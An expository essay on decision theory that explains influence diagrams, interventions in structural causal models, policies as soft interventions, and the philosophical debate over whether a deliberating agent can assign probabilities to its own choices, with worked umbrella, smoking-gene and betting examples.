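# Decision Nodes as Interventions in Influence Diagrams and Causal Models

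## Influence diagrams, causal models, and the difference between observing and intervening

An influence diagram is a graph that represents a decision problem. Its nodes represent what the agent is uncertain about, what it can choose and what it wants, and its arrows show which of these bear on which. The person who draws the diagram assigns probabilities to the uncertain quantities but not to the choice, and a computer can then work out which choice has the highest expected utility. For example, someone planning a holiday can include the probability of rain and the probability that the forecast is right, but not the probability that she will choose to go hiking. Leaving out that probability may just be a bookkeeping convenience, or it may reflect a real difference between what an agent predicts and what it decides.

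Decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson devised the influence diagram to replace the decision tree, in which every path through the branches is one full sequence of choices and events. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention to the mid-1970s. Their main paper existed only as a 1981 technical report, which readers had to track down, until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it more than two decades later (Horvitz, 2005, *From the Guest Editor*). In that paper, *Influence Diagrams*, Howard and Matheson (2005) complain that mathematical notation communicates poorly with most people. They wanted a diagram that clients could debate and a computer could solve.

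### Nodes, links and the missing factor

The uncertain part of an influence diagram is a Bayesian network. By the definition that Jensen and Nielsen (2013) give in *Probabilistic decision graphs for optimization under uncertainty*, a Bayesian network consists of a set of variables, arrows that never form a cycle, and one table of conditional probabilities per variable. The table for a variable A lists P(A | pa(A)), where pa(A) stands for A's parents, the variables with arrows into A. Multiplying the tables gives the joint distribution, and this product is the network's factorisation:

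P(a₁, …, aₙ) = P(a₁ | pa(A₁)) × … × P(aₙ | pa(Aₙ))

Missing arrows reduce the number of probabilities a diagram needs. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* gives an example in which a stock's value yesterday has an arrow to its value today, and today's value has an arrow to tomorrow's. No arrow runs from yesterday to tomorrow, so yesterday's value adds no information about tomorrow's for someone who already knows today's. If the stock can take ten values, a full joint table for the three days needs 999 numbers, while three smaller tables, one for each day, need 189 in total.

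In an influence diagram, the nodes for uncertain variables are called *chance nodes*, and there are two additional kinds of node. A *decision node* stands for a variable whose value the agent chooses. A *utility node* stands for a variable whose expected value the agent wants to be high, and its value is a function of its parents. Arrows into a decision node are *information links*, which show what the agent knows when it chooses. In another of Shachter's examples, a person picks a holiday activity after hearing a long-range forecast. Weather has an arrow to forecast, forecast has an information link to activity, and weather and activity both have arrows to satisfaction. There is no link from weather to activity because she pays the deposit before she sees the weather.

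The probability tables now cover only part of the graph. Heckerman and Shachter (2013), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, state what they do determine: a joint distribution for the chance variables *given* the decisions. With u for a setting of all the chance variables and d for a setting of all the decisions,

P(u | d) = the product of P(x | pa(X)) over all chance nodes X

Only the chance nodes contribute factors, one each, so the result is a separate distribution for each thing the agent might do and no distribution over what it will do. In the holiday example, the probability of a good forecast is the same under "hiking" as under "museum", because activity is not a parent of forecast or weather. But a neighbour who saw the holidaymaker lacing her boots would reasonably guess that the forecast had been good.

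Jensen and Nielsen leave out the factor for a decision node because the node is always under the decision maker's full control. Shachter leaves it out because nobody needs to supply the probabilities, since solving the diagram will determine them by maximising expected value. The first reason is a claim about what a choice is, while the second concerns only when the probabilities are determined and allows the node to have a distribution once the agent has a policy (a rule from what it observes to what it does).

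Either way, the arithmetic of a single decision never uses the missing number. With o for the agent's observations, Jensen and Nielsen write the expected utility of option d as

EU(d | o) = Σₓ U(x, d) P(x | o, d)

and the agent takes whichever option makes this largest. The probabilities are all probabilities of outcomes given an option.

Whether an act has a probability in an influence diagram also depends on whose diagram it is. In Jensen and Nielsen's running example, a poker game, the player's own card changes are decision nodes without probabilities, while the opponent's card changes are chance nodes with tables that encode how the player thinks the opponent plays. In Shachter's example of a medical screening test, treatment is a decision node for the patient and a chance node for the health care provider who is considering whether to offer the test. The treatment is the same in both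 diagrams, so the position of the person using the diagram must explain why it lacks a probability in one of them.

### Arrows that need not be causal

The expression P(x | o, d) can mean the probability of x for someone who has *learned* that d happened, or for someone who *makes* d happen. If every arrow ran from cause to effect, the graph would contain most of the information needed to distinguish the two. But arrows in ordinary influence diagrams need not be causal. An arrow into a chance node represents probabilistic relevance, and a missing arrow represents conditional independence.

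Heckerman and Shachter use a bet on a fair coin to show that relevance and causation can diverge. The chance of winning is 1/2 whether the bet is on heads or tails, so a modeller who leaves the coin out of the diagram needs no arrow from the bet to the result. But the bet does affect the result, because switching it would turn a win into a loss for the same coin toss. Their second example shows the reverse, a directed path without a causal effect. A person makes decisions about smoking and diet, genotype affects both lung cancer and cardiovascular status, and smoking does not affect cardiovascular status. If the modeller omits genotype, the diagram has a directed path from smoking to cardiovascular status, and removing any arrow would assert an independence that does not hold.

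Shachter illustrates the same problem with a gas tank, a gauge that indicates whether the tank is full, and a mission that needs a full tank. One diagram has arrows from tank to gauge and from tank to mission, while another has a chain from gauge to tank to mission. Both encode the same independencies, so passive observation of these three variables cannot distinguish them. They differ in what happens when someone tampers with the gauge, because this has no effect on the tank or the mission in the first diagram, but in the second, setting the gauge to full would fill the tank.

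Shachter defines a Bayesian network as *causal* if one can take an uncertain variable, cut the arrows into it, turn it into a decision node, and get a valid influence diagram. Jensen and Nielsen allow arrows to point in any direction as long as the model gives the right distribution, but they add that direction becomes critical when decisions act on variables in the graph, because an action's effects travel along causal links.

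*Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams* distinguishes three senses in which a decision and another variable can be dependent: the choice may affect the variable, seeing the variable beforehand may improve the choice, or the two may be statistically related, assuming the agent decides optimally throughout. The third is the familiar sense from probability theory, and it applies only after someone specifies how the agent will act.

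### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Shachter's arrow-cutting has an exact counterpart in the *do-operator* of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which works on structural causal models (SCMs). Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, take over Pearl's definition and trace the basic idea back to econometrics in the 1940s. An SCM contains

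- the variables inside the model;
- noise terms, which stand for outside factors that affect those variables;
- a function for each inside variable, which computes its value from its parents and its noise;
- a probability distribution over the noise.

All the randomness is in the noise terms, so once their values are fixed, the functions determine everything else. In the simplest case, the noise terms are independent of one another, and the joint distribution factorises along the graph as in a Bayesian network. Bareinboim and colleagues also allow variables to share noise terms to represent unobserved common causes.

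To intervene with do(X = x), one deletes the function for X, writes the constant x in its place, leaves every other function and the noise distribution alone, and recomputes. This is a *hard intervention*. It cuts all arrows into X, since a constant has no inputs. (Writing in a different function of X's parents, in place of a constant, gives a *soft intervention*.)

With independent noise, the effect on the factorisation is simple. The factor P(x | pa(X)) becomes 1, and every setting in which X has some other value gets probability 0. For any setting v of all the variables in which X equals x,

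P(v | do(X = x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | pa(Vᵢ)) over all variables Vᵢ except X

This is the *truncated factorisation*: the old product with one factor removed. Observing X = x works differently. The observer keeps all the factors, throws out the settings in which X has another value, and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1. Side by side, for v in which X equals x, the two operations are

P(v | X = x) = P(v) / P(x)

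P(v | do(X = x)) = P(v) / P(x | pa(X))

where the second line assumes that the denominator is not zero. The two agree if the parents of X make no difference to its probability, as when a coin toss assigns patients to treatments. Otherwise, seeing X = x is evidence about the parents, and shifts belief toward those parent values that make x likely. Setting X = x leaves beliefs about the parents where they were.

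In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the treatment with the higher recovery rate under observation has the lower rate under intervention. A patient's age U is uniform between 0 and 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest patients (U of 0.8 or more) and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient on treatment 0 recovers if U is below 0.4, and a patient on treatment 1 recovers if U is below 0.4 − Δ, where 0 < Δ < 0.4. With Δ = 0.1, 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 recover in the clinic's records, and nobody on treatment 0 does, because only patients too old to recover receive treatment 0. If treatments were assigned regardless of age, the recovery rates would be 40% for treatment 0 and 30% for treatment 1.

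The truncated factorisation has the same form as Heckerman and Shachter's product for an influence diagram: both have a factor for every variable except the one that somebody controls. An SCM starts with a function for the action (in the clinic, the physicians' habit of sorting by age), which the do-operator deletes, whereas an influence diagram has no such function to begin with. Bareinboim and colleagues notice a similar contrast in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error. Its standard models don't specify how the action variables are set, whereas an SCM includes whatever process would set them if the learning agent didn't intervene. The shared form suggests that a decision is an intervention but doesn't prove it, partly because the influence diagram's product predicts the effects of acting only if the relevant arrows are causal, and the coin and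 gas gauge examples show that they may not be.

### An invented example: the smoking gene

Heckerman and Shachter mention an old story in which a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself does not cause the cancer. In reality, smoking does cause lung cancer. The numbers that follow are invented to make the two kinds of probability easy to compare.

One person in five carries the gene. Carriers smoke with probability 0.75 and non-carriers with probability 0.25. Carriers get cancer with probability 0.5 and non-carriers with probability 0.05, in each case whether they smoke or not. The graph has two arrows, from gene to smoking and from gene to cancer. In a population of 1,000 that matches these probabilities exactly, the counts are:

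| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carriers | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Non-carriers | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Cancer among carriers | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Cancer among non-carriers | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Cancer rate | 85/350 = 0.243 | 55/650 = 0.085 | 140/1,000 = 0.14 |

An observer who learns that somebody smokes should use the first column. In symbols,

P(cancer | smoke) = (0.2 × 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.05) / 0.35 = 0.085 / 0.35 ≈ 0.243

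P(cancer | no smoke) = (0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.05) / 0.65 = 0.055 / 0.65 ≈ 0.085

Smokers get cancer almost three times as often as non-smokers, entirely because they are more likely to carry the gene. The probability that someone is a carrier rises from 0.2 to about 0.43 (150 out of 350) when we learn that they smoke, and falls to about 0.08 when we learn that they don't.

For the intervention, drop the factor for smoking and sum over the gene:

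P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

The same sum gives P(cancer | do(no smoke)) = 0.14, because smoking does not appear in it. Of the 1,000 people, 140 would get cancer whether a government forced them all to smoke or banned tobacco. For someone who knows their gene status, observing and intervening give the same risk, which is 0.5 for a carrier and 0.05 for a non-carrier, with or without cigarettes.

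Suppose a person who hasn't had a gene test is deciding whether to smoke. She values the pleasure of smoking at 5 units and would count cancer as a loss of 100. The first pair of probabilities associates smoking with an extra expected loss of about 15.8 units, so she should abstain. Under the second pair, smoking adds no expected loss, so she should smoke. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, uses the second kind of probability in the formula for expected utility. He warns that if patients used the first kind, they would stay away from doctors to lower the probability that they are seriously ill. He thinks causal inference research has settled the matter, though he grants that it still seems to baffle philosophers.

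They are baffled partly because it is unclear how the model represents the person making the decision. The figures 0.75 and 0.25 are the probabilities that people with and without the gene take up smoking, and presumably many of those people thought about it first. If she thinks it over and then starts smoking, she might count as one of the 350 smokers, with a cancer risk of 0.243, or as having set the variable from outside the model, which would leave her risk at 0.14.

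## What a policy supplies to a decision node

Whether the smoker counts as one of the 350 depends on the policy assigned to her decision node. An influence diagram has a joint distribution over all its variables only once a policy is specified, and each possible policy gives one such distribution.

To see what is missing, suppose someone hears a weather forecast and then decides whether to take an umbrella to work. The diagram comes from *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods* (Shachter and Peot, 2013; originally 1992) and has the same arrows as the holiday diagram, with the umbrella in place of the activity. The numbers are invented. Rain has probability 0.3, and the forecast is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather. Taking the umbrella is worth 60 whether or not it rains. Going without is worth 100 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains.

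Multiplying the tables for weather and forecast gives four probabilities:

| | Rain forecast | Dry forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Dry | 0.14 | 0.56 |

These hold if she takes the umbrella, and they also hold if she leaves it at home, because the umbrella affects neither the weather nor the forecast. Written out for both options, the table has eight entries that add up to 2, so it can't be a joint distribution over weather, forecast and umbrella. To get one, we have to multiply each entry by the probability that she picks that option after hearing that forecast. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, give the general formula. In the notation used so far, with u for the chance variables and d for the decisions,

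P^π(u, d) = P(u | d) × the product of π(d_D | pa(D)) over all decision nodes D

where d_D is the option that d contains for node D. The diagram provides the first part and the policy π provides the second.

### The structural causal influence model

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, build the same gap into a structural causal model. Their *structural causal influence model* (SCIM) is a tuple ⟨G, E, F, P⟩, in which

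- G is a *causal influence diagram*, an influence diagram in which every arrow represents causal structure, including the arrows into decisions;
- E contains one noise term for each variable in G, decisions included;
- F contains a function for each variable *except* the decisions, which computes the variable from its parents and its noise term;
- P is a probability distribution over the noise terms, which are independent of one another.

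All variables have finitely many values, and the values of utility nodes are real numbers. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to the statistician Philip Dawid, who described such a model in 2002, and they restrict themselves to diagrams with one decision, D. A policy is then a function

π: dom(Pa(D)) × dom(E_D) → dom(D)

where dom stands for the set of possible values and E_D for the noise term of D. Adding π to F completes the set of functions. The result, M_π = ⟨E, V, F ∪ {π}, P⟩, with V for the variables in the graph, is an ordinary SCM with an ordinary joint distribution, and all of Pearl's definitions of interventions apply to it.

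In the umbrella example, the noise term for the weather is "rain" with probability 0.3 and "dry" otherwise, and the weather equals its noise term. The noise term for the forecast is "right" with probability 0.8 and "wrong" otherwise, and the forecast's function returns the actual weather if the noise is "right" and the opposite if it is "wrong". The umbrella also has a noise term, such as a fair coin, but no function. The policy "take it if the forecast is rain" doesn't use the coin, while the policy "take it if the forecast is rain, and otherwise toss the coin" does. So a SCIM includes the randomness that an agent could use, and leaves open only what the agent does with it.

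### A policy as a soft intervention

A policy is a function of the decision's parents and noise term. A soft intervention, as Everitt and colleagues define it, replaces a variable's old function with a function of this kind. If an SCM already described the umbrella owner's habit as a function of the forecast and the coin, switching her to a new policy would be a soft intervention on that SCM. A SCIM has no existing function for the decision, but adding π gives the same SCM as replacing an existing function with π. Hammond and colleagues' formulas for a soft intervention and a policy have the same form, since both multiply new factors for some variables by the old factors for the rest.

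Their soft interventions can also change which parents a variable has. A policy can't do this, because a decision's parents are the variables the agent gets to observe, and the umbrella owner can't decide to respond to the actual weather. In other problems the agent does choose its inputs. Bareinboim and colleagues' treatment of causal reinforcement learning includes agents that select which variables to observe when making soft interventions.

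A policy is a function of the decision's parents, so the information links stay in place. If the umbrella owner follows the forecast, a colleague who sees her arrive with an umbrella can infer that the forecast was for rain, and should raise the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. Under a hard intervention, in which someone pushes an umbrella into her hand whatever the forecast, the colleague should stay at 0.3. Choosing a policy therefore preserves a statistical connection between act and circumstances that fixing the act would destroy. The exceptions are policies whose output doesn't vary with the forecast, such as "always take it".

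### Which probabilities exist before the policy does

Some probabilities are the same under every policy, so they are defined before the agent has one. Everitt and colleagues note that this holds for any set of variables that are not descendants of the decision, meaning that no directed path leads from the decision to them. Weather and forecast are such variables, so all four numbers in the table above are the same under any policy. The probability that she takes the umbrella and her expected utility are undefined until she has a policy.

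Without a policy, probabilities *given* the decision are also undefined, even for variables that are not its descendants. The probability of rain is 0.3 under every policy, but the probability of rain given that she takes the umbrella is 0.63 if she takes it only after a rain forecast and about 0.10 if she takes it only after a dry one. Other policies give values in between.

This affects how to read P(u | d) in the influence diagram's product formula. The vertical bar means that d is held fixed, and the formula gives rain together with a rain forecast a probability of 0.24 under "take". Somebody who sees the agent with the umbrella, and knows that she follows the forecast, should give that combination a probability of 0.63. Holding d fixed and conditioning on an observed d agree in general only for policies that don't respond to what the agent observes.

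They do agree once the observations are on the right-hand side as well. Write o for what the agent observes before a single decision, and take any u that includes o. Under policy π,

P^π(u | d, o) = π(d | o) P(u | d) / [π(d | o) × Σ P(u′ | d)]

where the sum runs over all settings u′ of the chance variables that include o. The factor π(d | o) appears above and below the line, so it cancels unless it is zero. For the umbrella owner, the probability of rain given a rain forecast and an umbrella is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 0.63 under every policy that sometimes takes the umbrella after a rain forecast. Her expected-utility calculation needs only probabilities of this kind, and that is why she can find the best policy without first having one.

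The same distinction applies to the smoker. In the story, smoking doesn't cause cancer, so her risk of cancer before she looks at any evidence is 0.14 under every policy. If she can't observe her gene and the noise at her decision is independent of it, no available policy can make smoking depend on the gene, so her risk given that she smokes is also 0.14. A SCIM assumes by definition that the noise is independent of the gene, but anyone who thinks the gene works through the desires she deliberates with will reject that assumption.

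### Solving the umbrella problem

The forecast is for rain with probability 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38. In that case

EU(take | rain forecast) = 60

EU(leave | rain forecast) = 100 × 0.14/0.38 ≈ 36.8

and she should take the umbrella. After a dry forecast, which has probability 0.62,

EU(take | dry forecast) = 60

EU(leave | dry forecast) = 100 × 0.56/0.62 ≈ 90.3

and she should leave it at home. The expected utility of this policy is

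0.38 × 60 + 0.62 × 90.3 ≈ 22.8 + 56 = 78.8

Without a forecast, she would leave the umbrella, because leaving it gives 0.7 × 100 = 70 and taking it gives 60. Hearing the forecast is therefore worth 8.8 to her.

One can also treat the problem as a single choice among strategies, each of which gives an action for every possible observation. *Evaluating influence diagrams with decision circuits* (2012) describes this conversion. Without randomisation, there are four strategies here. Always taking the umbrella is worth 60, never taking it 70, following the forecast 78.8, and doing the opposite 51.2. Randomising can't improve on 78.8, since it only averages the better option with the worse one after at least one forecast. Everitt and colleagues define an *optimal policy* as any policy with the highest expected utility, which allows for ties, although this example has none.

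The umbrella decision now has a distribution. She takes the umbrella with probability 1 after a rain forecast and 0 after a dry one, so with probability 0.38 overall. Shachter and Peot say that the decision node has no distribution until this point, when they replace it with a random variable they call the optimal policy. Solving the diagram can thus turn a decision node into a chance node.

### Giving the decision node a distribution anyway

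It is also possible to put in a distribution at the start. Cooper (2013), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, a paper originally from 1988, does this so that any algorithm for Bayesian networks can solve influence diagrams. He deletes the information links but keeps a list of them, and he gives every option some probability strictly between 0 and 1. He then replaces the utility node with a true-or-false chance node V, whose probability of being true is the utility rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

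P(V = true | parents of V) = (utility − lowest utility) / (highest utility − lowest utility)

In the umbrella example, the probability that V is true is 0.6 with the umbrella, 1 without it in dry weather and 0 without it in rain. After a rain forecast, the algorithm computes this probability as 0.6 given "take" and about 0.37 given "leave", so it picks "take". Cooper says that the prior probabilities of the options are "not critical", because the algorithm always sets the decision to a definite value before it computes anything. The priors cancel here as they did earlier. His condition that no option has probability zero (full support) prevents division by zero.

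Shachter and Peot use a uniform distribution, and for them the uniformity does matter. They keep the information links, enter "V is true" as if somebody had observed it, and ask which option is now the most probable. This is an early form of what is now often called *planning as inference*: assume success and infer the act that probably led to it. It works because of Bayes' rule. With o for the observations,

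P(d | V = true, o) = P(V = true | d, o) × P(d | o) / P(V = true | o)

The denominator is the same for every option, so if P(d | o) is too, the most probable option has the highest expected utility. In the umbrella example, "take" has a probability of 0.62 after a rain forecast and 0.40 after a dry one. Picking the more probable option each time gives the optimal policy.

A third possibility is to use a distribution over what the person usually does. A friend who has watched the umbrella owner for years may well have such a distribution, and *Evaluating influence diagrams with decision circuits* starts with a Bayesian network in which a friend's umbrella is an uncertain variable with an arrow from the weather. Suppose the umbrella owner is forgetful and takes her umbrella with probability 0.3 after a rain forecast and 0.05 after a dry one. Cooper's method is unaffected, since 0.6 is still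 more than 0.37. But if Shachter and Peot's method started from this habit, the probability of "take" given success and a rain forecast would be about 0.41, and the method would recommend leaving the umbrella at home. She leaves it so often that "leave" remains the more probable option even though it succeeds less often.

The next table shows what happens to other quantities. Its third row shows the result of using the planning-as-inference probabilities as if they were a policy.

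| Probability of taking the umbrella after a rain forecast / a dry forecast | Overall probability of taking it | Rain, given umbrella | Rain, given umbrella and rain forecast | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform: 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 65.0 |
| Habitual: 0.3 / 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 71.7 |
| Planning as inference: 0.62 / 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 67.9 |
| Optimal policy: 1 / 0 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 78.8 |

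Only the fourth column is the same in every row. Inferring the weather from the umbrella, or predicting how well the day will go, gives a different answer in each row, so if the distribution is chosen arbitrarily, the answer is arbitrary too.

The third row does worse than never taking an umbrella. The probabilities 0.62 and 0.40 rank the options correctly, but someone who randomised in those proportions would often pick the worse option. Assuming success also distorts beliefs about the weather. With the uniform distribution, it lowers the probability of rain from 0.3 to about 0.14, because success is more common on dry days. Shachter and Peot avoid both mistakes. They take the most probable option for each observation, write it into the node as a rule, and compute the expected utility from the new network without assuming success. In the umbrella example, the probability that V is true is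 then 0.788.

The optimal policy would be a poor distribution to start from. Under it, she never takes the umbrella after a dry forecast, so that combination has probability zero in the resulting network, and the probability of rain given that combination is undefined. The diagram gives 0.10. We need a number for the option she rejects to show that rejecting it was right.

### More than one decision

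With several decisions, even the expected utility of an option can depend on the arbitrary probabilities assigned to later decisions. Suppose that the umbrella owner must first decide whether to buy the forecast for 5 units. If the umbrella node still has its uniform distribution, her expected utility before the payment is 65 with or without the forecast, so buying it appears to lose 5 units. If she will instead make the best umbrella choice given what she knows, her expected utility is 78.8 − 5 = 73.8 with the forecast and 70 without it, so she should buy it. The uniform distribution on the umbrella decision doesn't cancel when she evaluates buying the forecast, because she can't condition on a choice she hasn't yet made.

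The standard remedy is to work backwards. *Probabilistic Inference in Influence Diagrams* (Zhang, 2013) describes how Shachter and Peot's method finds the best rule for the last decision, replaces the uniform table with it, and moves to the previous decision. Jensen and Nielsen solve their poker game the same way, turning the player's policy for the final bet into a probability table before they consider the second change of cards. Cooper's algorithm takes the maximum over the options at every later decision, so it never averages over his priors.

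When an agent doesn't know what an earlier decision was based on, her best choice can depend on the rule behind that decision. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker who knows whether he is hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm then sees his education but not his temperament. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one. Suppose one worker in five is hard-working. If all workers go to university, a degree carries no information, and the firm expects −1 from hiring a graduate and −0.2 from rejecting him. If only the hard-working ones go, it expects 3 from hiring and −1 from rejecting. The firm sees the same degree in both cases but should reject the graduate in the first and hire him in the second, because the worker's rule determines what the degree is evidence for. Following earlier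 work on games, Hammond and colleagues call one decision rule *strategically relevant* to another if a change in the first can stop the second from being optimal. When one person makes all the decisions and forgets nothing, she knows everything her earlier choices were based on, so the rules behind them don't affect which option is best now.

### Output rather than input

This supports Shachter's practical reason for leaving out the distribution, that solving the diagram will determine it. *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2011) likewise treats the strategy as the output of evaluating a diagram. A modeller would have to solve the problem before entering the right distribution for the umbrella decision, and would have to replace any other distribution afterwards.

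This reason doesn't require that a choice be a special sort of event. Zhang's method, which he designed to need less computation than Shachter and Peot's, gives uniform distributions even to some *chance* variables. When solving for the last decision, he discards the real probabilities of observed variables with no parents among the remaining variables, since the calculation conditions on their values anyway. Other variables can also lack a distribution. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends SCIMs with "root variables", which have neither a probability distribution nor an equation and serve as open inputs to the model. A decision node differs from the other variables in these models because the utilities and the rest of the diagram determine what should go into it. This doesn't rule out that an agent also has a probability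 for its own act while deliberating, though many philosophers deny that it can.

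## Whether a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its own choices

The umbrella owner's friend has a probability for her taking the umbrella, and she could have given one herself last week. According to the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, she should not have one while she is making up her mind. Levi's slogan for this is that deliberation crowds out prediction. What the two of them reject is an *act credence*, the probability that a deliberating agent assigns to an act it is now choosing whether to perform. ("Credence" is the philosophers' word for degree of belief.)

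### A weak and a strong thesis

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the claim that deliberation crowds out prediction. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent doesn't assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any of its options. The strong thesis is that it assigns them no probabilities at all. If someone is 70% sure that she will take her umbrella while still deciding whether to, she violates only the strong thesis.

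Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepts Rabinowicz's strong thesis more or less as worded but calls Rabinowicz's weak thesis false, for two reasons. The first is a quibble, that a person choosing between two acts can be certain that she will do one or the other. The second is that a probability of 0 doesn't always mean certainty that something won't happen. If there are infinitely many equally likely options, each has probability 0, but any of them could still be chosen. Levi's own weak thesis therefore requires only that the agent regard every option as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing she is certain of rules it out.

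The strong thesis covers only the present choice. Levi lets agents assign probabilities to other people's choices and to their own later ones. It also leaves alone probabilities *given* an act, which are the ones an influence diagram uses. But it reaches further than acts, because for any event E that is more likely given act A than without it,

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)]

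Anyone who has the three probabilities on the right has an act credence, whether she wants one or not. In the smoking gene example, the probability of being a carrier is about 0.429 for smokers and 0.077 for non-smokers. If the woman deciding whether to smoke applies these figures to herself and also gives herself the overall probability of 0.2, she is committed to

P(smoke) = (0.2 − 0.077) / (0.429 − 0.077) ≈ 0.35

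Under the strong thesis, she must either deny that the population's figures apply to her choice or assign no probability to her own genes. Levi accepts consequences of this kind. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor forecasts the agent's choice and puts money in boxes accordingly, and causal and evidential decision theory disagree about what the agent should do. Levi argues that such cases are not proper decision problems, because describing them requires assigning probabilities to the agent's own options.

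### Bets on one's own acts

Decision theorists often measure a person's probability for an event by the bets she would take. If she would buy or sell a bet that pays $1 in case of rain for 40 cents, her probability of rain is 0.4. Spohn argued in 1977 that the method breaks down for acts. His argument, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, has these steps:

1. Having a probability for something means having a betting rate for it, a ratio of price to payout at which one would take either side of a bet.
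2. Whether an agent should accept a bet on her own act depends on the net gain and not on this ratio.
3. So she has no betting rate for the act, and therefore no probability.

Suppose that act A is worth 10 to her and act B is worth 9. Somebody offers her a bet that costs 2 and pays 5 if she does B. With the bet, B is worth 9 + 5 − 2 = 12, so she should take the bet and do B, even if B was the last thing she expected to do. Here is the same offer next to two others:

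| Bet on B | Price divided by payout | Value of B with the bet | Best plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costs 2, pays 5 | 0.40 | 12 | Take the bet and do B |
| Costs 0.4, pays 1 | 0.40 | 9.6 | Refuse the bet and do A |
| Costs 20, pays 23 | 0.87 | 12 | Take the bet and do B |

She accepts one bet at a ratio of 0.40, refuses another at the same ratio, and accepts a third at 0.87. No single probability for B explains this pattern. Her acceptance shows only that a gain of 3 is enough to make B her best option.

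Rabinowicz objects that the argument assumes the agent is sure of doing B once she has taken the bet. If she suspects that she might do A anyway, out of habit, she risks ending up with 10 − 2 = 8 and may prefer to refuse. But if she is sure that she will act rationally and knows what is rational, she is sure what she will do, which contradicts the weak thesis. He then repairs the argument by pointing out that merely offering her the bet makes her more likely to do B, so her response can't reveal how likely B was before the offer. The repaired argument may also rule out probabilities for next month's acts, which Levi allows, because a bet today on going to the gym next month makes going more likely too. Rabinowicz considers letting Levi imagine that the agent forgets the bet as soon as she has made it. That works for next month's act but not for the present one, because she has no time to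 forget. He concludes that *if* probabilities are betting rates, a deliberating agent has none for her options.

Small stakes, which Spohn himself mentions as a condition for the betting test, might avoid the problem. The second bet in the table is small enough that its gain of 0.6 can't make up the difference of 1 between A and B. It therefore gives her no reason to switch, and she will take it only if she thinks she might do B regardless. If she thought the chance of such a slip was 50%, the bet would have an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. Small bets can therefore reveal an agent's doubts about herself. However, when two options are tied, which is when people tend to be least sure what they will do, no stake is small enough, because any gain would give the agent a reason to choose one option over the other.

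An agent with no doubts about herself runs into a different problem, which is the basis of Levi's own argument. Let her choose between A and B as before, and offer her a bet on A that costs C and pays 5. She now has four options:

- do A with the bet, worth 15 − C;
- do A without it, worth 10;
- do B with the bet, worth 9 − C;
- do B without it, worth 9.

At any price below 5, A with the bet is the best of these, and at exactly 5 it is no worse than A alone. Her betting rate for A is therefore 1. If her betting rate is her probability, she is certain that she will do A. By the weak thesis, B is then no longer an option for her. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so a rational agent's only options would be the ones it is rational to choose, and the principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi thinks that these principles must sometimes exclude something the agent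 could have chosen, so he gives up act probabilities. He stresses that act credences are not incoherent in themselves. His argument depends on this requirement and on equating credences with betting rates.

Rabinowicz replies that being willing to do A *and* bet on it doesn't imply being willing to take the bet by itself. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but he won't want to accelerate if he doubts whether he will swerve. Levi answers that the agent in his case can't have such doubts, because "do A with the bet" is one of her options, and an act counts as an option only if the agent is sure to carry it out if she chooses it.

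Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, attacks other steps in Levi's argument. Rational people have evidence of their own lapses, so they needn't be certain of choosing rationally. Someone who is certain may not yet have worked out which option is rational, and until she has, she can't exclude any of them. And being certain that she will choose the red wine doesn't make her unable to choose the white. The second objection seems to me the most damaging, since Levi's argument is strongest for an agent who sees immediately which option is best, and that agent has nothing to deliberate about.

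Both critics also reject the assumption that credences are betting rates. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying. The bet would change his confidence, but this hardly shows that he had none before the offer.

Rabinowicz describes a kind of bet that would not influence the act it is about. The agent commits to a bet on an act B at a fixed price without knowing whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. Since she can't tell whether doing B would win or lose her money, the deal gives her no reason to do it or avoid it. Suppose her probability for B is 0.4 and the payout is 5. At a price of 2, buying and selling both have an expected value of 0. At a price of 3, buying has an expected value of −1 and selling +1. If she judges the deal by the worse side, she will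 accept only when the price divided by the payout equals her probability. Rabinowicz concedes that people rarely know so little about which side they will get, and that she would reject the deal under Levi's rule for choosing under uncertainty. Act credences can therefore be connected with betting in principle, but nobody could use this bet to measure them.

### Whether act credences are useless

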